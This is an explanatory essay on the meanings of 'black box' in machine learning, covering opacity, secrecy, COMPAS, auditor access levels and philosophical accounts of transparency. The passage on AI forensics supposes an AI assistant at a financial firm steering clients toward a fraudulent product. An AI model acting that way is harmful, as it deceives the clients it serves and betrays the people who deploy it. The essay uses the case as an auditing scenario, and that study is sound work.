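# What "Black Box" Means for Machine Learning Models

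## Learned models, statistical uncertainty and where the term "black box" came from

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs someone knows without knowing its workings. In machine learning, the term usually refers to a model, a program that takes in information about a case, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, and returns a prediction. People call models black boxes for different reasons. A company may keep its model secret, or a model may be open to inspection but have too many parts for anyone to follow. Sometimes engineers can trace every step of the arithmetic but still cannot explain why the predictions are right. There is no generally agreed criterion for the term, and most of the disagreement is about what it takes to "know" the workings.

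Opacity is the property that keeps a person from knowing or understanding how a model works. A model is readable if a person can follow its computation. Other authors use "interpretable", "transparent", "white-box" or "glass-box" to mean much the same thing. Statistical uncertainty seems to be separate from opacity, and nearly every model has it, whether or not anyone can read the model.

### From old cases to a prediction

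To build a learned model, someone first chooses an architecture, the fixed form of the calculation. A training procedure then sets the parameters, the numbers in that form, using past cases whose outcomes the builder knows.

Take a bank that wants to predict whether an applicant will default on a loan. Its analysts might choose logistic regression, a standard architecture for yes-or-no outcomes, with two inputs. Suppose (the example is invented) that training on the bank's old loans gives this:

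log-odds of default = −2 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.03 × income in thousands

The architecture here is the decision to multiply each input by a number and add up the results. The parameters are −2, 0.8 and −0.03. A computer, rather than anyone at the bank, found them by searching for the three numbers that make the recorded defaults and repayments as probable as possible, so that borrowers who defaulted get high probabilities of default and borrowers who paid get low ones.

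The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Statisticians work with log-odds because a sum like the one above can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. A loan officer can check the calculation with a pocket calculator. For an applicant with 2 missed payments and an income of 40, the sum is −2 + 1.6 − 1.2 = −1.6, which corresponds to odds of about 0.20, or a probability of about 17%. A third missed payment would raise the log-odds to −0.8 and the probability to 31%.

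Real credit scoring has long used the same quantity, though rarely on this scale. Bruce Hoadley of the scoring company Fair, Isaac described its methods in a comment on *Statistical Modeling* (2001), a paper by Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had helped develop several of the techniques below. In Hoadley's simplified description, the inputs are 24 numbers, the monthly bills and payments for one year. Engineers could derive thousands of variables from these before deciding which to keep.

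A decision tree instead puts the applicant through a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether this person has missed more than one payment and, if so, whether their income is under 50. Each branch ends in a prediction, for example the share of past borrowers on that branch who defaulted. Training picks the questions and the cut-off points. Trees can be very easy to read. Breiman once showed a large one, about the causes of delay in criminal trials, to a room of Colorado judges. One split separated out District N, where cases took longer, and afterward he heard a judge say he had always known the people there were dragging their feet.

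A random forest consists of many such trees, perhaps a hundred. The training procedure grows each tree on a slightly different version of the data and randomly limits which inputs it may use. The forest's answer is the one most of its trees give. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F.

A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. The next layer takes those outputs as its inputs. Training typically starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the error. Even a toy network for the loan problem, with two inputs, ten units in the middle and one at the end, has 41 parameters if each unit has its own constant. None of them gives the effect of a missed payment the way 0.8 does.

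### Two kinds of uncertainty

The 17% expresses uncertainty about whether the applicant will default, and the figure is itself uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in outcomes that the model's inputs do not determine. If the model is right, about 17 in every hundred applicants with two missed payments and an income of 40 will default, but the bank cannot tell from those two inputs which 17. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model or parameter values are right, and more data can reduce it. A different batch of old loans might have given a parameter value of 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the estimate for the same applicant would then be 14%. Statisticians have formulas for both kinds of uncertainty, which also arise with trees, forests and networks.

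Epistemic uncertainty is different from epistemic opacity, despite the similar name. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant elements at a given time. The bank's formula is opaque to a clerk who has never seen it, however much data went into it. An analyst with the formula on her desk does not have this problem, though she may still be quite unsure about the 0.8.

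### The engineers' box

Engineers used the concept of a black box long before anyone worried about forests of decision trees. Someone who needs an amplifier cares what output voltage it gives for a given input voltage, and doesn't need to know how the circuit works. During the Second World War, staff of the Radiation Laboratory at MIT housed radar components in black-speckled cases, and the name seems to have spread from there. In the 1950s and 1960s, cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in both machines and living things, took the concept from electronic engineering. According to Petrick, in *Building the Black Box*, they understood it in quite different ways and applied it to digital representations of the human brain, among other things.

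Norbert Wiener gave one definition of a black box in a footnote to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948). It is a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, but for which "we do not necessarily have any information of the structure" that does this. In a white box, the builder has set the relation between input and output according to a definite plan. Wiener found both terms convenient but "of not very well determined usage", which remains unsettled.

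Wiener wanted to use white boxes, whose structure is known, to copy black boxes, whose structure is not. He would feed the same random electrical noise into the unknown device and a set of simple white-box circuits, multiply the device's output by each circuit's output, and average the product over time. The average gives that circuit's share in the copy. With suitable feedback, the circuits could adjust their own shares until the whole assembly behaved like the device, although the two might be built quite differently inside. This is a kind of training in which the white box learns, since its form is fixed and its adjustable numbers are set from inputs and outputs.

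The psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby studied what an experimenter can learn about a box from the outside. In his *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the experimenter records the inputs and outputs and sorts the record by what followed what. If the same input in the same state always leads to the same result, the record can be reduced to a table that predicts the box's behavior but does not show its wiring. Ashby described a heavy wheel turning in liquid at the end of a spring, and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With the right values, the two produce identical outputs for any sequence of inputs, so an experimenter who can see only the inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart.

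Some black boxes respond differently to the same input, and Ashby had two remedies. The experimenter can look for a variable missing from the record, like the chemist whose results become regular once he allows for traces of chloride. Or the experimenter can predict averages or probabilities instead of each step. Nobody can forecast the colour of the next throw of a roulette wheel, but the probability of red stays at about a half. Similarly, the loan model gives a steady 17% for a certain sort of applicant without predicting the outcome for any individual. The theory of black boxes therefore included uncertainty from early on, and treated it as a question about which variables the experimenter records and what he is trying to predict.

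People can also treat something as a black box when they know how it works inside. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, uses the example of a city's pollution. The amount of fuel entering the city is enough to estimate the carbon dioxide it produces. Tracing every tank of fuel to a particular building is possible, but would only make the calculation harder.

In *A General Black Box Theory*, the philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge (1963) expressed this deliberate lack of interest in a box's contents mathematically. He represented every kind of stimulus and response by a channel between the box and its surroundings. The response is in general a nonlinear functional of the input, so it can depend on the input's whole history and need not be proportional to it. Bunge worked out the cases in which the box transmits its input perfectly, damps it or amplifies it. Because the theory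 does not depend on what is in the box, it applies to physical, biological and social systems alike. Bunge also called it superficial for the same reason. He built it to show both the uses and the limits of describing a system from the outside.

### From nature to the model

In all of this the box is the thing under study, and a model is something the investigator makes in order to predict or imitate it. Breiman's 2001 paper starts out with the same arrangement. His box is nature. Input variables *x* go in at one side, responses *y* come out at the other, and inside, nature does something to connect them. One of his own cases came from the 1970s, when the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted twelve hours' warning of high ozone in Los Angeles. The *x* was a set of more than 450 weather readings and the *y* was the next day's ozone level. The box was the air over the city, where sunlight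 cooked exhaust fumes into ozone. (The project failed, because the final predictor raised too many false alarms.)

Breiman divided statisticians into two "cultures" by how they treat the inside of the box. Data modellers assume a form for it, such as a logistic regression, then estimate the parameters and draw conclusions about nature from them. He put 98% of statisticians in this group. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as complex and unknown. They look for any function of *x* that predicts *y*, such as a decision tree or a neural network, and judge it by its accuracy. Looking back at the split in *The Two Cultures*, Kass (2021) describes computer scientists who largely ignored traditional statistics and often succeeded anyway.

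In this picture, the bank's formula is a guess at what goes on inside nature's box. The 0.8 describes the formula, so the bank can learn about borrowers from it only if the guess is a good one. Breiman complained that statisticians kept forgetting this.

Late in the paper, Breiman also applies the term "black box" to learned models. He concedes that the most accurate prediction methods "are also complex black boxes", and he redraws his diagram with neural nets, forests and support vector machines in place of nature. There are now two black boxes, "where ours seems only slightly less inscrutable than nature's". His friends in biostatistics had told him that doctors can interpret logistic regression, and he granted that doctors had no hope of interpreting fifty trees hooked together.

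Breiman had trained a forest on the records of 155 hepatitis patients to predict who survived, and he wanted to know which of the 19 variables mattered. For each tree, he took the patients whose records had not been used to grow it, shuffled the values of one variable among them, ran their records through the tree again and counted the extra errors. Variables 12 and 17 stood out. Breiman found this without reading the trees, by running the kind of input-output experiments that would have been familiar to Ashby, although he could have printed out the program in full.

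The statisticians who replied in the same issue used the term just as freely. Brad Efron of Stanford described algorithms as black boxes with enormous numbers of adjustable parameters, sometimes more parameters than data points. D. R. Cox of Oxford used "black-box" for an approach that predicts directly from the data without trying to model the process behind them. None of them explained the term, so it was probably already familiar.

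Writers on AI today mostly use "black box" to refer to the model rather than to nature. In a typical example, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that the "black box nature" of advanced AI systems makes it hard for the public to accept their decisions as legitimate. He applies the term to both the factors behind a single decision and the general rules built into the system.

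The older definition does not fit machine learning models very well. Wiener called a box black because the investigator might have no information about its structure. The engineers who train a neural network choose its structure and can print every weight, so in that respect the network is closer to Wiener's white boxes, which adjusted themselves to copy a black box, than to the black box itself. If the network is still a black box, it must be for some reason other than missing information about its structure, and people disagree about what that reason is.

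People also disagree about whether uncertainty is part of what "black box" means. Suppose the bank's formula and a neural network both give 17% for the same applicant. The loan officer can follow the formula's calculation but not the network's, yet she is equally unsure in both cases whether the applicant will repay. This suggests that opacity and uncertainty are unrelated. But she may find it harder to judge how far to rely on the network's 17%, and some would count that as uncertainty too.

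## The black box as a model kept from view

In the simplest sense, a model is a black box to anyone who is not allowed to see its code, its parameters or the data behind it. The bank's loan formula has just three parameters, but an applicant who receives only a refusal letter cannot know what they are.

There is a good case for defining the term by access. People who disagree about what it takes to understand a model can still agree on whether a given person has the parameters. It is also clear who could end this kind of opacity, since the bank could choose to publish its formula, while publishing a random forest would not be enough to make it understandable. The definition also fits the complaints of people with secret scores, who may only want to know what counted against them and whether it was true.

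In *The Black Box Society*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015) used the term in the usual sense but also had the flight recorder in mind, because companies that hide their methods keep detailed records on everyone else. Pasquale regarded being able to scrutinize others while avoiding scrutiny as a form of power. On that view, a secret score would be objectionable even if it were always accurate.

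In one of his cases, from September 2011, supporters of the Occupy Wall Street protests noticed that the movement's hashtags were missing from Twitter's list of trending topics and accused the company of suppressing them. Twitter replied that the list depended on how quickly tweets about a topic were arriving, not on how popular the topic was. That may well have been true, but users could see only the tweets and the list, so they could not check.

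In a 2016 review of *The Black Box Society*, Alan Rubel credited Pasquale with connecting actual secrecy, legal secrecy and deliberate obfuscation to wider social problems. If "black box" means that outsiders lack access, obfuscation fits less well than the other two, because an outsider might have all the documents and still learn very little from them.

Secrecy is also only one of three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. The others are technical illiteracy, and the scale and character of learning algorithms. If the bank will not release its formula, the problem is secrecy. If it publishes the formula, an applicant who doesn't know what a logarithm is will still struggle to understand it, but a friend with some statistics could explain it. If the bank uses a forest of a hundred decision trees, the friend can't explain it either. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*,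 a 2026 paper by the philosophers of science Doboszewski and Elder, similarly separates opacity that arises only for some users from complexity that affects all users equally. Anyone who defines black boxes by access needs another term for the opacity that remains once the secrecy is gone.

### COMPAS and a three-rule list

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a score that US courts and parole authorities use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the formula secret. The score runs from 1 to 10 and requires answers to more than 130 questions. Questions on a sample form include how often the person has barely enough money to get by, how often they moved in the past year, and whether a parent ever went to jail.

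In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is proprietary, too complicated for any human to comprehend, or both. She considers COMPAS proprietary but apparently not too complicated, because its documentation indicates that people could interpret the model if they had it. COMPAS is also not a machine learning model, since experts designed it from surveys and their own knowledge.

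Rudin's definition is clearer on this point than the rest of her paper, where she calls COMPAS "overly complicated", mainly because someone has to enter so many answers by hand. Even a formula that is simple to follow can be easy to get wrong in practice. She calculates that if clerks get 1% of the answers wrong, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. (With 130 answers and independent errors, the figure is about 73%.)

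Glenn Rodriguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score, as Rudin (2021) recounted in a talk. Someone in his position can check the answers on the form but needs the formula to show how much a wrong answer changed the score. Publishing the formula does not prevent such mistakes. The Public Safety Assessment, a published score with only nine factors, has also led to a lawsuit over a miscalculation.

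One defense of secret formulas is that they might be better than public ones. Rudin sets this short list beside COMPAS:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

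Nobody wrote these rules by hand. They come from CORELS, an algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, developed with Rudin as one of the team. Given a stock of possible conditions, CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. With λ at 0.005, a longer list is worth having only if each added rule removes errors on at least half a percent of the training cases. The number of possible lists is enormous, so the algorithm calculates a bound on how well any list with a given beginning could do. If that bound is worse than the best list so far, it discards every list with that beginning. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list built from those conditions would score better on the training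 data.

The team compared such lists with COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida, collected by the news organization ProPublica. They split the records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score (5 or above) as a prediction of another arrest within two years. On average, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, with standard deviations across the ten tests of 1.8 and 1.9 percentage points. The difference is much smaller than the variation from one test to the next. Because the 66.5% is an average over the lists from all ten rounds, it describes the method rather than any one list.

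The result comes from advocates of readable models, but Angelino and colleagues point out that Dressel and Farid also reached a similar accuracy in 2018, using a logistic regression on age and prior convictions. The secret model seems to have been no more accurate than the readable ones, at least in this county and with this cut-off. Neither COMPAS nor the lists did especially well, since both were wrong about one person in three. Two models with the same accuracy can still disagree about individual defendants.

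The secrecy also made it harder to settle ProPublica's 2016 accusation that COMPAS was racially biased. ProPublica's analysts had built a linear model to approximate the scores, and it depended on race even after they accounted for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the linear model may have depended on race because it misrepresented the effects of the other variables, and the real formula might not use race at all. The rule lists do not use race, yet they wrongly predicted an arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones, much as COMPAS did. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records. Anyone can trace this pattern to the inputs of the rule lists, but outsiders can only argue about what the COMPAS formula probably does.

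Rudin also thinks that secrecy encourages complexity. If a proprietary model has only a few terms, competitors could easily reconstruct it from its predictions, so its owner has a reason to add more. A secret model might therefore also become hard to understand.

### Black-box access in audits

In testing and auditing, "black-box" usually describes the tester's access to the model rather than the model itself. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out levels of access for outside evaluators of advanced AI models before release. With black-box access, evaluators can send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but cannot examine anything inside the model. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible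 next words or the activations (outputs) of some hidden units. With white-box access, evaluators can see all the activations and the gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would affect the result. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further).

An evaluator also needs documents and time, which Charnock and colleagues treat separately. Two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Good access to the weights would have limited use in that time.

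The same model can be a white box to one tester and a black box to another. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has grey-box access, with the assistant's logs and instructions but not the weights of the underlying model. The model's outside supplier has white-box access, with the weights and the training data, and can check whether someone tampered with the data. An outside regulator has black-box access and sees only inputs and outputs. The three investigators can reach different conclusions about the same incident.

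Companies' own teams may have full access to a model, while outside researchers can often only query it, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers still decide what access outsiders get.

A model can be easy to understand even when an auditor has only black-box access to it. An auditor could test the bank's loan formula this way without learning how short it is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts it as an advantage that the same methods work on any kind of model, whatever its inner workings. It argues that an auditor needs at least black-box access for an informative audit, because this access provides evidence about the actual system under review.

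Researchers don't fully agree on what each kind of access includes. Charnock and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune a model as white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with training data and source code. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include training data in white-box access, but admit that real investigators often have mixed access, such as the weights without the data. Checking whether someone has access is therefore easy only once everyone agrees on what that access should include.

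### What disclosure would and would not change

Suppose a company releases everything about a large language model, including the code, all the weights and the training data. (The developers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek already release some of this.) If a black box is a model that someone keeps from view, this model is no longer one. But an expert still couldn't tell why it gave a particular answer just by reading its billions of weights. Most people would still call it a black box, because it is too complex for humans to understand.

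Suppose the Florida courts had adopted the three-rule list and kept it secret. It would have been as much of a black box to a defendant as COMPAS, although anyone who saw it could have understood it within a minute. A judge could solve the defendant's problem by ordering the court to publish the list. Such an order would not help with the language model, because nobody has the explanation.

People who define black boxes by access can reply that access is necessary even if it is not enough. Pasquale treats the demand for transparency as only a first step. Outsiders who cannot see a model may be unable to investigate even an obvious failure. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air quality predictions from a proprietary machine learning model by the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their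 cars. Rudin says we will never find out why. Investigators with access to the model and its data might not have found the cause either, but they could have looked for it. Access also helps with models that nobody fully understands. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who can see a model's activations can probe it for weaknesses more effectively than those who can only query it.

This reply is mostly right, but a simple enough model can be understood even if nobody discloses it. If the bank's website gives a probability of default for any figures entered, a visitor who correctly guesses the form of the equation can recover the whole formula, apart from rounding, with three queries. With no missed payments and no income, the site returns 11.9%, which corresponds to log-odds of −2, the formula's constant. One missed payment raises the log-odds to −1.2, so each missed payment adds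 0.8. With an income of 10 thousand and no missed payments, the log-odds are −2.3, so each thousand of income subtracts 0.03.

The visitor needed either the formula or enough freedom to experiment, as in Ashby's work. Experimenting with a few queries would not be enough to recover a large network, which has far too many parameters. It also does little for people scored by a secret formula, even a simple one, because, as Rudin notes, outsiders may not be able to query a proprietary model at all. A defendant with a COMPAS score has the result of a single query and did not choose the inputs.

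## The black box as a model people cannot understand

The bank could publish its model, code and old loan records, and people might still not know why it refused someone a loan. This would be likely if the model were a large neural network. Many authors reserve the term "black box" for models that people cannot understand even with a complete copy.

In this sense, a model can be a black box even to experts who have full access to it. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering deep neural networks to decide which particle collisions to keep. The sorting software keeps only 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. The new algorithms are faster than the old ones, but the physicists cannot reconstruct why a network kept one collision and discarded another, and some of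 them called the change a nightmare.

"Understand" is no clearer than "know". Authors who agree that a black box is a model people cannot understand still disagree about what there is to understand and who has to understand it.

### Humphreys and the relevant elements

Much of the philosophical debate goes back to a definition that Paul Humphreys (2009) wrote for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raised few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys replied that simulations push humans away from the centre of science, because they produce results through a process that no human can follow.

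Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. The bank's formula is opaque to the clerk who has never seen it, but not essentially, because the opacity ends when somebody shows it to her. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science were essentially opaque, because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

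It is unclear how strong this "impossible" is. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Carlos Zednik (2019) treats it as a practical limit that depends on a person's time, money and computing power, so better tools for analysing a model could make some essentially opaque processes less so. Humphreys also allowed for knowers who aren't human. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that Humphreys considered forms of science that AI systems could follow and people could not. A process could then be essentially opaque to every human and still be transparent to something else.

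Humphreys borrowed an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg that shows how much depends on the word "relevant". Suppose a computer could track every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of computer tape, and the water's temperature or turbulence would be hard to find in it. Someone who had read the whole tape would know all the elements at the level of molecules, but might not have noticed that the water was turbulent. Whether the process is opaque to this person depends on whether the relevant elements are molecules or eddies, and Humphreys says only that relevance depends on the kind of process. He adds that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to include.

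Claus Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this leaves the definition unclear, because a calculation can be divided into elements in many ways. The toy network for the loan problem, with its 41 parameters, could count as two elements, one for each layer of calculation, or as 71, if every multiplication, addition and use of the curve is separate. Beisbart sees a dilemma. If the elements are large, they are clearly relevant, but they are few enough that a scientist can easily know something about each, so the process isn't opaque. If they are as small as single additions, a big model has far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

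He also asks what it takes to know an element of a process. A person might know that it exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs were, or whether its result is correct. Letting each person's interests decide what is relevant does not help, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had tried to repair the definition in 2018 by treating a simulation as a long argument, in which each state follows from the one before. On Beisbart's reading of their proposal, a simulation is opaque if nobody can check by hand that its steps are correct. The model for this is the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The proof required checking more than a thousand configurations, too many for a person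 to check in a reasonable time. Beisbart agrees that this definition removes the vagueness, but considers it too narrow to cover everything people mean by opacity. It seems especially narrow for machine learning, because a loan officer who cannot understand a neural network's answer isn't usually worried about arithmetic errors.

Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Opacity is then a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding, much as fragility is a disposition to break. A glass is fragile even while it is safe on a shelf, and a model can be easy to understand even if nobody has looked at it yet. Under Humphreys's definition, the bank's formula is opaque to the clerk until she sees it, but under Beisbart's it hardly seems opaque at all, because most people with a little training could understand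 it after one look.

His account also allows comparisons. A forest of a hundred trees is more opaque than one of its trees, and a large tree is more opaque than a small one. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro, 2020) likewise argues that opacity comes in degrees. The drawback of defining opacity by difficulty is that the definition now depends on what "difficult" and "understand" mean, as the earlier one depended on "relevant". That seems a reasonable trade, since people can at least test how difficult a model is by asking others to explain its outputs.

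By "humans", Beisbart means people of roughly average ability, or scientists of average ability when the subject is scientific. He doesn't think the exact level matters, because simulations are opaque wherever one sets it. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, ask whether particle physics contains fundamental opacity as well as contingent kinds. They define fundamental opacity for agents in general, whereas people might overcome the contingent kinds. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from people's limitations. If he is right, opacity is sometimes a property of the system alone, and definitions that mention a person get its source wrong in those cases.

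### Three ways to read the loan model

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, took a more practical approach in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He thought people were using "interpretable" for several different things, and he separated three ways in which a model can be transparent. The bank's formula passes all three of his tests:

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.03 × income in thousands

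A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The loan officer can do this in under a minute because the formula has two multiplications, two additions and a conversion from log-odds to a probability.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation in the model have an intuitive explanation. The inputs here are easy to understand. The 0.8 means each additional missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2, and the −0.03 means each extra thousand of income lowers them by about 3%.

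Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training can be pictured as a search over a landscape, where each location is a possible choice of parameters and the height is the error on the old loans. For logistic regression, the landscape is a single bowl, so a procedure that keeps going downhill will reach the bottom from any starting point. Mathematicians can prove this without seeing the data. A neural network's landscape has many valleys, so training from different random starting weights can produce different networks, and there is generally no comparable proof that training will find the best one.

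Now suppose the bank wants more accuracy and gives the same kind of model 500 engineered features, which are inputs calculated from the raw data. One might be a customer's largest bill of the last three months divided by their average payment over the nine months before that. The model still multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results.

A person can no longer usefully simulate the large linear model. One prediction takes 500 multiplications, 500 additions and a conversion. At ten seconds each, that is nearly three hours of work, not counting the time to calculate the features. The toy neural network needs only 71 operations, which would take about twelve minutes, so by this test it is easier to follow than the large linear model.

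The model also becomes less decomposable, because nobody has an intuition about what a ratio of bills to earlier payments should do to the risk of default, particularly when the model contains forty similar ratios. Even a familiar input can have a puzzling parameter. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, the parameter for vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs identify the old, the very young and people with weak immune systems. These groups are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, so if the inputs don't identify them, vaccination can appear to increase the risk of flu.

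Only algorithmic transparency remains largely intact. With 500 features, the landscape is still bowl-shaped, although its bottom may be flat. For example, if two features are exact copies, training can divide the weight between them in any proportion without changing any predictions.

Lipton argues that linear models are not always more interpretable than deep networks. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs that mean something to people, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a doctor's notes. A linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match their accuracy. An analyst may therefore have to choose between understanding the training procedure and understanding the inputs.

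Lipton is right that "linear" doesn't guarantee "readable", as the 500-feature model shows. But his argument is a weaker defense of deep networks than it might seem. Decomposability also applies to parameters and calculations, and a weight in the middle of a network is no easier to explain intuitively than the weight on a peculiar ratio. A network with millions of weights isn't simulatable either. At most, the two models are hard to understand in different places. The bank's original formula is still easier to understand than either of them.

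Creel argues that simulatability does not make a whole model transparent if it only requires working through the steps from one input to one output. Suppose the first question in an enormous decision tree is whether the application form is complete, and a "no" leads straight to a refusal. Anyone can follow that path, but it doesn't show how the tree treats complete forms. Requiring a person to follow every path would be a better test. But the number of possible inputs may be unlimited, so the person would need to know how the parts of the model relate to one another to tell how it treats every input.

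She similarly objects to Humphreys treating speed as a source of opacity. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast for anyone to follow, but a programmer can still understand it afterwards by reading the code and logs. Slowing down a very large program would not help anyone understand it, because checking every step might take longer than a human lifetime.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

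Creel considers only opacity that skilled people face, and sets aside two of the sources Burrell identified, secrecy and technical illiteracy. She distinguishes three things that an expert might or might not know about a program.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Programs produced by artificial evolution often lack it. In genetic programming, a computer assembles many candidate programs from small pieces, runs them on a task, and mixes and mutates the pieces of the most successful ones. After many rounds, the best program may work well and yet be so long and strange that its makers can't tell what method it uses, even though they can read every line.

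Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, did the same calculation with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the answers. The comparison exposed previously unknown coding errors. Cosmologists had known what the packages were supposed to calculate, but not exactly how the code did it.

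Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. For example, cosmic rays can flip individual bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes that measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe, corrupting the data. Reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal such an error, since both may be correct.

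Even the bank's formula can lack run transparency. If a clerk types an income of 40,000 into a field measured in thousands, the formula subtracts 1,200 from the log-odds and the probability of default drops to almost zero. A loan officer who fully understood the formula could still be baffled by the result until she saw what the clerk had typed.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. She thinks Humphreys was wrong to expect that breaking a program down into acceptable steps would reveal its overall method. In a small neural network, an engineer can trace each unit's response to an image through to the final classification, but may still not know why the network gets the image right or how much each unit contributed. The engineer has a good deal of structural transparency but lacks functional transparency.

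Gaining just one of the three kinds of transparency can be useful. Researchers at Google wanted to know what features an image-recognition network used to identify dumbbells. They started with random noise and repeatedly altered it so that the network would classify it more strongly as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers suspected that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. The pictures did not make the network's weights any easier to read, but Creel counts them as a gain in run transparency because they revealed something about the training images that the network's successful classifications would have concealed.

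Florian Boge, another philosopher of science, drew a related distinction in 2021 between how a network learns and works and what it has learned. Greif gives his terms as h-opacity, where an observer has no insight into how a model operates, and w-opacity, where the observer has no insight into what it represents. Boge considered w-opacity especially characteristic of machine learning, because a network can pick out features of the data that nobody chose and that its training procedure does not identify. (Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity, which Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, apply to medicine, divides the subject differently again.)

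Zednik retells an old story, with a warning that it is probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Its builders could have known every detail of the training procedure and still missed this, while someone who was told about the clouds would know the most important thing about the network without understanding its arithmetic.

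### One black box for every audience

Zednik accepts Humphreys's view that opacity is relative to a person, and tries to say which elements are relevant to whom. On his account, a relevant element is something the person can cite to explain the system's behavior, such as a weight, a high-level pattern the network has learned, a piece of hardware, or a feature of the outside world. The explanation a person needs depends on the job they have to do.

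He takes his main example, a loan model, from a 2018 paper in which Richard Tomsett and colleagues sort the people around a machine learning system by role. He combines these roles with four questions based on the work of David Marr, a vision scientist who distinguished several levels at which to explain how a brain or computer processes information.

| Question | Who typically asks it | An answer in the loan system |
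|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | The teller who enters the data | It takes a date of birth in the form YYYYMMDD and returns a risk value |
| Why does it do that? | The back-office employee, the applicant, the regulator | A value of 0.794 indicates a fairly high financial risk, perhaps because of a low income |
| How does it do that? | The engineers | It combines the inputs into certain internal categories and uses those to reach the value |
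| Where does it do that? | Engineers in charge of hardware, sometimes applicants and regulators | It stores and processes the data on particular machines in a particular country |

On Zednik's account, answering the "why" question requires studying the environment in which the model learned and now operates. The regulator who wants to know whether the model penalizes people born abroad has to connect its inputs and outputs to facts about applicants, and she may not need to examine its internal workings.

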